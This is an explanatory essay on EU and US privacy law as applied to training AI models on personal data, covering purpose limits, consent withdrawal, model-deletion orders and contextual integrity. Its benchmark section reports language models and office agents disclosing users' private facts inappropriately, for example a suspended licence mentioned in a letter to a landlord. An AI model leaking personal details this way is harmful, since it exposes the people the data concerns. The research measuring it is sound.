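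The GDPR does not stop the hospital from handing over the model, because the weights are not personal data. It does apply when the insurer analyses a particular applicant's voice. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent, because the insurer will otherwise reject them. The insurer could also build the prediction into a larger risk model and never store or display it. Or it could ask for the anonymised dataset instead of the model and train its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider such a request for data realistic because UK Biobank, a large British health research database, has shared anonymised data with insurers.

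They propose one rule for models and another for datasets. A company may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were and that the model's training and use follow them. The dataset rule also covers anonymous data, so a company could not avoid it by removing names. Developers of models that others could reuse in high-risk ways would also have to register with a supervisory authority.

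This supplies the missing premise, but on different grounds from the opening argument, which rests on what the patients agreed to. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are at least as concerned about people who were never in the training data, such as the insurance applicants. In their view, a trained model gives its owner power over anyone it can be applied to, and the danger grows as public control over its possible uses shrinks. If they are right, the limit should stay on the model even when no trace of any individual patient remains in it.

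Similar reuse is a concern for larger medical models. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) describe six hypothetical cases, including a general-purpose AI system trained without renewed consent on data that patients had released for clinical research. They argue that existing privacy laws mainly address the direct handling of data and give little guidance on what a model may reveal later.

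The proposal suits the voice model, because all its data came from one group of patients for one purpose, but it fits a shared model badly. Applied literally to the running example, it allows only research after round 3 and no use at all after round 4. It also has no equivalent of the compatibility test, so it would bar harmless new uses along with harmful ones. A legislator could add such a test, but would then have to decide which uses of a model are compatible with the many different reasons people had for writing millions of documents.

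Companies could also weaken the rule by choosing broad purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of an intended purpose, "medical care", is fairly definite, but a company that collects data "to develop AI" would also satisfy the rule while committing to almost nothing. If regulators insist on narrow purposes, the burden falls partly on the businesses that use the models. In the ICO's consultation, some financial firms that deploy AI worried that a developer's choice of purpose would limit their own purposes and block beneficial uses.

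Enforcement would also be hard. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and an inspector who finds a copy usually cannot tell from the weights whose notes were used in training. The duty to prove where the data came from helps because it falls on the company that trained the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that misuse may come years later, through a company that has acquired or merged with the original developer. A limit attached to the model would bind that company too.

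They expect the rule to help research on balance, by protecting it against abuse of its results. That is plausible for hospitals that depend on volunteers, who may hesitate to take part if an insurer could end up with the model. For a company building a general-purpose model, the rule would mostly be a reason to keep restricted data out of the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU governments are trying to make training on personal data easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that includes a new GDPR article on AI. The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken protections.

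The AI article concerns legitimate interest, a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised on 10 November, list three conditions under current law. First, the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest. Second, the company must need the data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way that would be as effective. Third, under the balancing test, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the legitimate interest.

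The member states at first rejected the article. They explicitly opposed it in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and the draft of 21 May still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By September it was back, as Article 88bis, in a leaked text from the Irish presidency. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms.

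According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, Article 88bis of the approved text says a company may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system or model. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour.

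The text is stricter about sensitive data, such as health records. A company may not gather it for training on purpose, and must delete any it finds that got in incidentally. Where deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This fallback limits who sees the data, but the data still influences the model. It would not cover the clinic notes in round 3 of the running example, because the company added them deliberately.

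By contrast, the privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that Article 88bis would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even for people who were never an AI company's customers and for chats they wrote decades ago. It says the safeguards add nothing because the right to object and the duty to organise compliance would apply anyway. Max Schrems, who speaks for noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, urged governments to reject the leaked version because it would let big technology companies exploit students' and teachers' data.

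noyb is right that the listed safeguards are mostly existing duties. Its claim that the processing would be automatically lawful seems too strong if, as Cornelißen reports, the article refers to the existing legal basis and so keeps the balancing test. The real worry may be how companies and authorities would carry out that test once the law names AI as a legitimate reason.

The GDPR requires a compatible purpose as well as a legal basis, and Article 88bis, as Cornelißen describes it, provides only the legal basis. A company that wants to train on decades-old chats would still have to show that training is compatible with the reason it collected them, unless the final text changes that rule too.

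Another part of the package could matter more for purpose limits. The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If the clinic sent coded notes to a company that could not identify the patients, the GDPR, including its limit to research, would not apply to the company's training. Only the contract with the clinic would still bind the company. The exception would not apply to a company that processes the notes on the clinic's behalf. The notes would also become personal data again if the company receiving them passed them to somebody who could identify the patients.

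Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, opposes this direction. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises the paper he wrote for the firm in October. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's proposal to redefine personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue and that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. He also argues that the exceptions to purpose limitation in Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, weaken the rule where people need it most.

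Supporters see the package as a clarification. The Irish minister Helen McEntee promised simpler rules with "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke did not consider the Commission's original version a fundamental change of policy and expected it to bring more legal certainty. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE thought that version did not go far enough. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomed the package as a necessary first step but described it as largely an administrative clean-up.

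The Council's text is not law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters. The European Parliament must adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that a draft that two parliamentary committees negotiated in June largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Until the three institutions agree, a company that wants to train on old data must pass the existing balancing test if it relies on legitimate interest, and the compatibility test if training is a new purpose.

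## Withdrawing consent after a model has learned

A company that relies on consent avoids the balancing test and the compatibility test, but people can withdraw their consent at any time. Withdrawal works well for something the company can simply stop doing, such as sending a newsletter. It is harder to apply to training, because by the time a patient changes her mind, the company has already finished training on her notes and may go on using the resulting model for years.

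### What valid consent requires

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. In the running example, the clinic may not make treatment depend on the patient's agreeing to research, because then she would not be choosing freely. The form must name the purpose and state that she can withdraw. She must actively agree, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Because the notes concern her health, her consent must also be explicit.

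Under Article 7(3), she may withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. Once she withdraws, the company can no longer rely on her consent, but what it did earlier remains lawful. If her consent was valid, training on her notes for research in round 3 was lawful, but replaying them in round 5 would be unlawful.

Article 17 then requires the company to erase her data without undue delay, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. This covers her notes in the research files, the replay buffer and anywhere else. The article makes an exception for scientific research if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The company could hardly claim this exception for one patient among thousands, but it might for one of six patients with a rare disease, whose unusual notes are also the kind that models tend to memorise.

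### How an opt-out differs

Many AI companies never ask for consent. They rely on legitimate interest, and people who dislike this can object under Article 21.

| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | No training | Training, if the company passes the balancing test |
| To stop future training | Withdraw, without giving a reason | Object, on grounds relating to one's own situation |
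| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests |
| Training already done | Stays lawful | Stays lawful if the company passed the test |

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the GDPR contains no explicit right to opt out of AI training apart from this right to object. Some companies offer more than this right requires. Meta lets both users and non-users opt out unconditionally, according to *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, although critics still consider this too weak.

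Meta's offer follows a suggestion in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which lists an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test. Such an opt-out is therefore partly a concession a company makes to avoid having to ask for consent. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, but a five-hour training cycle leaves almost no time to do so.

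*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection law has no legitimate-interest basis, so a company generally needs fresh consent to train a model on data it collected for another purpose. Any part of a consent that goes beyond what the stated purpose requires is void.

People can object in time only if they know about the training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which the regulator tries to influence products before any processing begins. According to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the scheme covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Meta and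 OpenAI. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions. Some companies thought they had good reason to say little, for instance because fraudsters could evade a detection system they knew about. The DPC told companies that no explanation after processing makes up for failing to inform people beforehand. This matters for a model that keeps learning, because a late objection can only affect later rounds of training.

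### Is running the model a use of the data?

Suppose the company has deleted every copy of the patient's notes but still uses checkpoint 4 to answer questions. If running the checkpoint is a continuing use of her data, the company has lost its legal basis for that use and must change or retire the checkpoint. If the use ended when training did, it remains lawful under Article 7(3), and her withdrawal affects only future training rounds.

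In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that keeping a trained model can count as continuing to use the personal data it learned from. Under their test, which is close to the EDPB's, a model is itself personal data if somebody can retrieve personal data from it by reasonable means. The GDPR counts storing and sharing personal data as processing, so a company needs a legal basis to keep, publish or deploy such a model, and people can demand that their data be erased from it.

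Data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark disagree. They hold that training turns text into abstract probability weights, and that a model resembles a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from people's data but not the data itself. Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of the information is irrelevant under the GDPR, and that nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get that person's details back. A model's answer can also identify someone even if it is partly wrong.

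They also edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". They take this as evidence that the weights store personal data. After the edit, a differently worded question still produced "Trump".

These replies refute the claim that models never contain personal data, but they do not settle the patient's case, because her notes occur in only one document while a president's name occurs in countless. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, so a model can hold retrievable data about some people and none about others. On this reasoning, since her withdrawal concerns only her own data, running checkpoint 4 still uses that data if and only if somebody could reasonably extract her details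 from the checkpoint.

That answer seems right as a reading of the law, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The EDPB expects a company to document its claim that a model is anonymous. The patient cannot normally show that her notes are in the weights, and the company cannot show conclusively that they are not. Withdrawing consent will often affect the model if authorities resolve such doubts against the company, but very rarely if they resolve them against the patient.

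This test does not cover influence that nobody can trace to the patient. A company could fairly compare the model's general medical ability to a published average, which few volunteers who leave a study would expect researchers to recalculate. The comparison is weaker if the patient agreed to research and that ability now helps sell a support service.

### Does consent fail altogether?

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the problem extends beyond withdrawal to the original consent. They argue that people can consent to the first use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a generative model may later produce from it. They identify failures of scope and time, as well as what they call an autonomy trap.

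The scope problem affects people who do not know that anyone is using their data, as well as people who know but cannot foresee the outputs. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also produce hate speech or an endorsement of a politician in the actor's voice.

The patient in the running example is in a better position than the actor. She agreed to research, and like anyone who joins a study, she cannot foresee every finding, but she can understand the purpose, which valid consent requires. Her consent does not cover putting her notes into a model that also serves support and advertising. The company could have avoided this problem by training a separate research model, but it is much harder to avoid in a general-purpose model.

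The argument about time is stronger. Pistilli and Trevelin observe that data persists in the weights after withdrawal, that further training changes how it affects the outputs, and that those outputs may become training data for other models. They call the weakening link between the original permission and later uses "consent decay." All of this can happen to the patient's notes. But as training continues, the trace of her notes in the newest checkpoint usually fades, even as the model moves further from anything she agreed to.

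Pistilli and Trevelin also claim that residual effects may remain even after complete retraining. This is too pessimistic if the company retrains from checkpoint 2 without her notes, because nothing in that checkpoint came from her. But if support staff read out answers from checkpoint 3 during their calls, the call transcripts in round 4 contain text from a model that had learned from her notes, and the company would have to remove that text too.

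The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended in 2024 that model providers who still hold their training data retrain periodically to honour such requests, unless doing so would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, given the expense and environmental impact. Frequent updates do not solve the problem. A company that updates its model every five hours starts each update from the previous checkpoint, so it can run hundreds of updates without ever training a model that excludes the patient's notes.

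The autonomy trap is that consenting can reduce a person's later freedom. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of people who share their financial histories, which helps build the lending models that later restrict their access to credit. The patient could face something similar if an insurer set her premium using a model trained on her notes. Yet the model would probably treat her much the same even if she had refused, as long as thousands of others had agreed. Withdrawing consent cannot protect her from that, but a limit on the model's uses, such as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose, could.

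### People who never had a choice

Consent also fails when data about one person comes from another. A patient's notes may record that her sister has the same disease, even though the sister signed no consent form. Connecting an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using other software) to a mailbox creates the same problem on a far larger scale, because the mailbox's owner can agree to let the agent read it but can't agree on behalf of everyone who has written to her.

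The DPC (2026) addressed AI agents' access to private messages on 4 December, after several weeks of dealing with global technology companies over these agents and similar personalised tools. It pointed out that people who message a user are likely to have no idea that the user's agent might read their messages. Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private message services through such tools, but have now committed not to. The DPC says that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and considers it a serious intrusion on users and non-users alike.

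This protects correspondents better than a right to object would, because they do not have to know about the agent or do anything. It also takes effect before training, so nobody has to find a message in the weights. But the DPC does not name the companies, and it has obtained commitments from "several" of them, not necessarily all. It promises to monitor them and take further action if necessary.

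The statement covers only training, so an agent may still read a correspondent's message to answer it. Feedback is a harder case. If an agent summarises an email and the user marks the summary as bad, the company could turn that reaction into a reward, as Cursor does with its users' edits. The reward is a single number, but Cursor's training method also requires the text being rewarded. A company that kept its commitment strictly would have to discard both the reward and the text.

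The DPC's position is less absolute on health data and other sensitive categories. Companies may use such data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have agreed not to use it, and discussions continue.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes another way to give absent people a voice, in which assemblies of users and non-users hear evidence and then give or refuse consent collectively. In its hypothetical example, an assembly refuses to let a company train image generators on pictures that people uploaded years earlier, because users could not have known when they agreed to the original terms that such technology would exist. The company may ask again about pictures uploaded more recently, and a new assembly might allow some kinds of image and not others.

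An assembly could represent the sister or the correspondents, whom a consent form ignores, but it could also overrule them. Under the GDPR, one person's vote cannot count as another's consent, so an assembly could add a safeguard but not provide the legal basis.

### What companies promise

When a user opts out, companies generally promise to change what they do from then on. LinkedIn lets users object through a settings switch or a form, as the DPC described in November 2025. Since 2024, LinkedIn has told users on its help pages that opting out does not affect training that has already taken place. Meta's objection forms cover public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the DPC noted in its statement on Meta AI that the training plan excluded private posts. The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked.

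Under the consumer terms that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in August 2025, the company keeps a user's chats and coding sessions for up to five years if she allows training and for 30 days if she does not. If she later withdraws permission, Anthropic will not use her stored chats in future training runs, but they remain in runs that have already started and in models that already exist. Deleting a single conversation also keeps it out of future training.

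The retention period matters because a stored chat can enter any training run that begins while the company still has it. If the company keeps chats for five years, a user who opts out after one year prevents four more years of possible reuse, but the company promises nothing about models trained on her chats during that first year. Cursor's privacy policy gives its users about the same protection.

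### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required more than any of these companies promise. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC's order required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

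A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that their weight-loss app for children had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The settlement required them to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. In December 2023 the FTC proposed a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in its shops.

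These FTC orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the proceeds of a violation without first deciding whether its weights contain personal data. They are weaker precedents for withdrawing consent, because the FTC was punishing deception or unlawful collection, whereas the patient gave valid consent and later withdrew it. Everalbum comes closest, since its users had left and the company had promised to delete their photos. The models were also fairly specialised, and a company would lose far more if it had to destroy a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

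In Europe, the EDPB's Opinion confirms that authorities may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. They must first consider milder measures, such as a fine, a temporary limit on processing or the erasure of part of the dataset, and may consider whether retraining would repair the damage. The order must also be proportionate to the harm, the seriousness of the breach and the cost. One patient's complaint about a large shared model would rarely justify deleting it.

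In the best-known European intervention, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court in 2024 to prohibit X, formerly Twitter, from processing personal data to train its AI tool Grok. It was the first time the regulator had used this urgent power. According to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, X agreed to permanently stop using EU and EEA users' data for this purpose and to delete the datasets. The law firm's account doesn't mention a duty to delete or retrain any model already trained on them.

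## Contextual integrity as a test for training on personal data

Consent and purpose limitation depend on what people agreed to or were told when a company collected their data. Contextual integrity depends on what people in a particular social setting, such as a clinic or a school, can expect to happen to information about them. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. American privacy principles of the time restrained government agents, protected sensitive information and kept intruders out of private spaces, according to Radics's lecture slides *Privacy in Context* (2009). A private company that records people in the street may violate none of these principles, but many people still object.

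According to Nissenbaum, every social context has its own norms. Some determine what information is appropriate to reveal there. Others determine how people may pass it on, for example in confidence or only to those who need it. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people care most about whether information about them "flows appropriately". She rejects the view that privacy is a right to control that information or to keep it from others.

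### The five parts of a flow

Five parameters describe a flow of information. The *subject* is the person the information is about, the *sender* passes it on, and the *recipient* gets it. The *information type* is what the information concerns, such as a diagnosis. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which the information flows, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

Changing a single parameter can make an appropriate flow inappropriate. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist who is treating her, but may not gossip about them with the same specialist over dinner. Each person's role (doctor, employer, sister) matters, not their name. The subject of the information need not be its sender, so the theory also covers relatives who appear in a patient's notes but never signed a consent form.

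Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, give a procedure for judging a new practice. The analyst identifies the context, describes the information flow by its five parameters, and compares it with the norms for such flows. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a *lacuna*), the analyst must evaluate the practice itself by considering who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as justice and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. A practice can therefore break an established norm and still be acceptable, which answers an early worry that the theory would favour whatever people already do.

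### A norm written in logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) turned parts of the theory into formal logic. In its model, people and organisations in various roles send each other messages. Each message contains facts about its subjects, which the recipient learns. Norms determine which sequences of messages are acceptable.

One example comes from a US financial privacy law, under which a bank may not disclose personal information unless it gives the customer a notice. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces the formula, here with shorter names:

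IF send(bank, third party, personal information)
THEN PREVIOUSLY send(bank, customer, notice) OR EVENTUALLY send(bank, customer, notice)

"Eventually" has no deadline, so the bank can always reply that the notice is still to come, and an auditor can never establish that the bank has broken this version of the rule.

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, developed the logic further and expressed the whole privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, in it. They distinguish positive norms, which permit a message if a condition holds, from negative norms, which forbid it unless a condition holds. A message complies if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply to it and all of the negative ones. A simplified health rule of theirs, with some names changed, comes close to the running example:

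send(p₁, p₂, m, τ) ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ∧ health(t) → [doctor(p₂, q, τ) ∧ purpose(m, treatment)] ∨ ∃τ′ < τ : consents(q, p₁, p₂, t, τ′)

In words, suppose p₁ sends p₂ a message m at time τ, and m contains health information t about a person q. Then either p₂ must be q's doctor and the message must be for treatment, or q must have consented to this transmission at an earlier time τ′.

Under the norm as written, one past consent is enough forever, so withdrawing it changes nothing. The norm must also require that q has not withdrawn consent between τ′ and τ. Even then, it would restrict only messages sent after the withdrawal.

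The norm also depends on the sender having tagged each message with the person it concerns. The company can tag the clinic's files, but the update step discards the tags, and a model's answers have none. Datta and colleagues handle missing information by letting each condition be true, false or unknown. Their audit program checks what it can against a log and leaves the remaining conditions, including all questions of purpose, for a human to decide. Given a log of a chatbot's answers, the program would probably leave almost the whole norm to the human.

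### The clinic notes, step by step

The context of the clinic notes is health care, together with the medical research that patients commonly support. The information passes through several hands.

| Flow | Recipient's role | Transmission principle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient to clinic | Her doctor | In confidence, for treatment | Conforms |
| Clinic to company | Research partner | Her consent to research | Conforms |
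| Answer with her details to a researcher | Member of the study | The study's terms | Conforms if the terms allow it |
| Answer with her details to a support customer | Stranger | None that she accepted | Breach |
| Support answer that the notes improved but that reveals nothing about her | Stranger | None | Lacuna |

The table leaves out the training itself, because it is unclear who receives the notes when they enter shared weights. The company is the most sensible candidate. The model is a poor one because norms apply to people and organisations in roles, and a set of weights has no role in health care. The model's users are a poor one too, because they learn nothing until it answers them. The company already holds the notes, so the update passes them to nobody new, but it makes many later flows possible. On this view, there is one flow into the company and then a possible flow with every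 answer, each with its own recipient. If the company publishes the weights or gives them to a partner, that is another flow, of everything the new holder could extract.

This makes a shared model much harder to justify than a separate research model, even if the notes and the update step are identical. An answer that gives a support customer the patient's diagnosis also fails the evaluation. The customer gains almost nothing, while the patient could lose her job and has no say in who asks the questions. Patients who expect support customers to see what is in their notes may also tell their doctors less, which would harm the care that the norms exist to protect.

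*Big data governance of personal health information and challenges to contextual integrity* examines the controversial partnership in which the Royal Free, a British hospital trust, shared patient records with an AI company, Alphabet's DeepMind Health. The paper treats any movement of information to a context with different norms as a violation of contextual integrity. By that standard, the clinic's transfer to the company would itself be suspect. The five parameters allow a more lenient answer if the company acts as a research partner and keeps to the terms of the consent.

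### Where purpose fits

Contextual integrity includes purpose in two places, although purpose is not one of its five parameters. A transmission principle can include a purpose, such as "for treatment", and the context itself has purposes. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) formally defines a context as a set of purposes together with its roles, information types, norms and transmission principles. Nissenbaum (2013), in *Contextual Integrity*, says that good norms promote the purposes of their context.

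A company can choose its stated purpose but has no such control over the purpose of health care. Under contextual integrity, a broad stated purpose such as "to develop AI" would be just one more transmission principle to accept or reject under the norms of the clinic.

The tests give different results when a patient agrees to a use of her data that conflicts with the norms of health care. Suppose the company asks for explicit consent to train an advertising model on her notes, explains exactly what it will do, and she freely agrees. The company passes the consent and purpose tests, because her consent is valid and the use matches the stated purpose. Under contextual integrity, her consent is only one parameter, and the norms of health care hardly allow diagnoses to reach advertisers. The practice would probably fail the evaluation too, since the model could identify sick people who never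 disclosed anything.

*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) explains why consent should not settle whether a use of personal data is acceptable. Relying on consent assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Refusing to treat consent as decisive could fairly be called paternalistic towards a patient who does understand. This objection is weaker when the finished model will affect strangers and stronger when it will affect only her.

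Contextual integrity can also be more permissive than a rule based on consent alone. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, mention that American doctors must report certain diseases. Under contextual integrity, this reporting is appropriate even if the patient objects, because it serves public health. Purpose limitation also allows it where a law provides for it.

### Do language models respect such norms?

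*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants that store information about their users keep it within its context. The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It repeated the labelling ten times in each of three personas, whose attitudes to privacy ranged from strict to unconcerned, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels.

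The tested model received all the memories and wrote each message five times. Another model checked which facts the messages revealed. The violation score is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it should not have. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violations (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
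| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

The violation score counts a fact as leaked if it leaks in any answer, so the score rises with use. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each answer has about a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 answers. With one answer per task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. These scores are high for a careful assistant, but a score of 25% does not mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak.

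Models usually chose the right subject area but disclosed too much. For example, one message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced violations, but the model also left out necessary facts. Letting a model reason before answering helped, with little loss of completeness.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents in 125 invented situations. Each agent searched emails, chats and calendars, found four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see, and then wrote a message. The share of cases with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, with GPT-5 at 27.8%. Models that passed on more of the necessary items also tended to leak more. Models leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates. Unlike Mireshghallah and colleagues,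 Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning did not solve the problem, and larger models sometimes leaked more.

Judging compliance with a written law is also hard. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models on invented HIPAA cases and tested them on 107 real court cases. The most accurate model decided 79% correctly. But the published scores imply that the law permitted the disclosure in 87 of the cases, so always answering "permit" would have scored 81%. The best model caught only 5 of the 20 forbidden disclosures.

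Most of the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Continued training raises a more lasting concern. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking training, for instance to make a model more helpful, can weaken its ability to distinguish necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In one example, a model brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The company would have to test each new checkpoint for this problem, as it would for anonymity.

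The memory and office tests also give the model the information as text, so a researcher can list every fact that should stay private, which isn't possible when clinic notes are stored in the model's weights. If models mishandle facts they can read, a company should not rely on them to protect facts they have memorised.

### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most such research misapplies the theory. They reviewed nine earlier studies of language models, *GoldCoin* among them, against four requirements:

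- The study treats privacy as appropriate flow, and not as secrecy or data minimisation. One of the nine did.
- It judges flows by the norms of a social context. None did.
- It specifies all five parameters. Seven did.
- It evaluates whether the norms are ethically legitimate. None did, or even mentioned the procedure for doing so.

Most of the studies replaced norms with something easier to obtain, such as laws or survey answers. Laws are a poor substitute because a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate privacy. Surveys collect preferences, which can conflict with a norm that serves everyone, such as disease reporting. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that models change their answers when researchers reword a question or reorder the options, and that none of the nine studies controlled for this.

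*A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) finds that studies of how people use technology in general, not just AI, also rarely apply the full framework when they evaluate information flows.

The later tests are open to much of the same criticism. The labels in *CIMemories* come from GPT-5 playing characters based on consumer surveys, and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. *CI-Work* used GPT-5.2 to write the cases and judge the results, although human annotators agreed with its privacy labels 82.5% to 95% of the time.

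Still, the criticism weakens good scores more than bad ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only unanimous labels, which limited their test largely to cases where the answer is clear without an ethical inquiry. For example, a landlord should not know about a suspended licence. A model that fails such cases does not respect contextual integrity on any reading, but passing them shows only that a model avoids obvious mistakes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the earlier work, and mainly want researchers to claim less for it.

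### Objections to judging weights this way

A company might object that training blends patients' data into the model's weights, so there is no flow of any one patient's information to evaluate. As under the GDPR, that depends on whether somebody can extract a patient's diagnosis from the model. If somebody can, the answer that reveals it is a flow with a sender, a subject and a recipient. If nobody can, the objection holds for that patient, and only the general practice of training on patient data is left to evaluate.

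But a model can also create new flows of information about other people. Suppose the support model guesses from a customer's questions that he has diabetes, and the company sells the guess to an advertiser. He is now the subject, and the flow is inappropriate whether or not anyone can trace the guess to a particular note. The theory works better here than a rule about sensitive data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that AI's inferences undermine any protection based on data categories alone, and that protections must also take into account the people involved and the purposes of use. They also warn against assuming that AI can infer everything from anything. One of their examples is a study that claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of people's photos, but had identified depression only by questionnaire.

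Another objection is that society has no settled norms for AI training. The procedure allows for this by calling for an evaluation when no norm exists, but somebody still has to answer the questions the evaluation raises. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among researchers, governments and industry, which leaves out patients, who have the most at stake in the clinic notes. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, report progress on how a context's purpose justifies its norms, but say the theory needs more work on how contexts form and who or what determines their purposes. Until that work is done, a company can claim that AI development is a context of its own, with norms that suit the company. Long practice could make this claim seem natural, so Nissenbaum's distinction between what people do and what they ought to do is especially important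 here.

Finally, the theory provides a way to judge practices but no way to enforce those judgments. This is not a failure on its own terms, since Nissenbaum (2007) describes it as a framework for evaluating flows, and others have built enforcement on top of it. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes software that translates norms into rules and lets through exactly the flows that the norms allow. Systems that attach labels to data could keep applying similar rules as the data moves. In the running example, such software could have stopped the clinic notes before round 3, when they were still files with a known sender, subject and recipient. After the update, it can inspect only the model's answers, and it would have to recognise a patient's details in them without a label.

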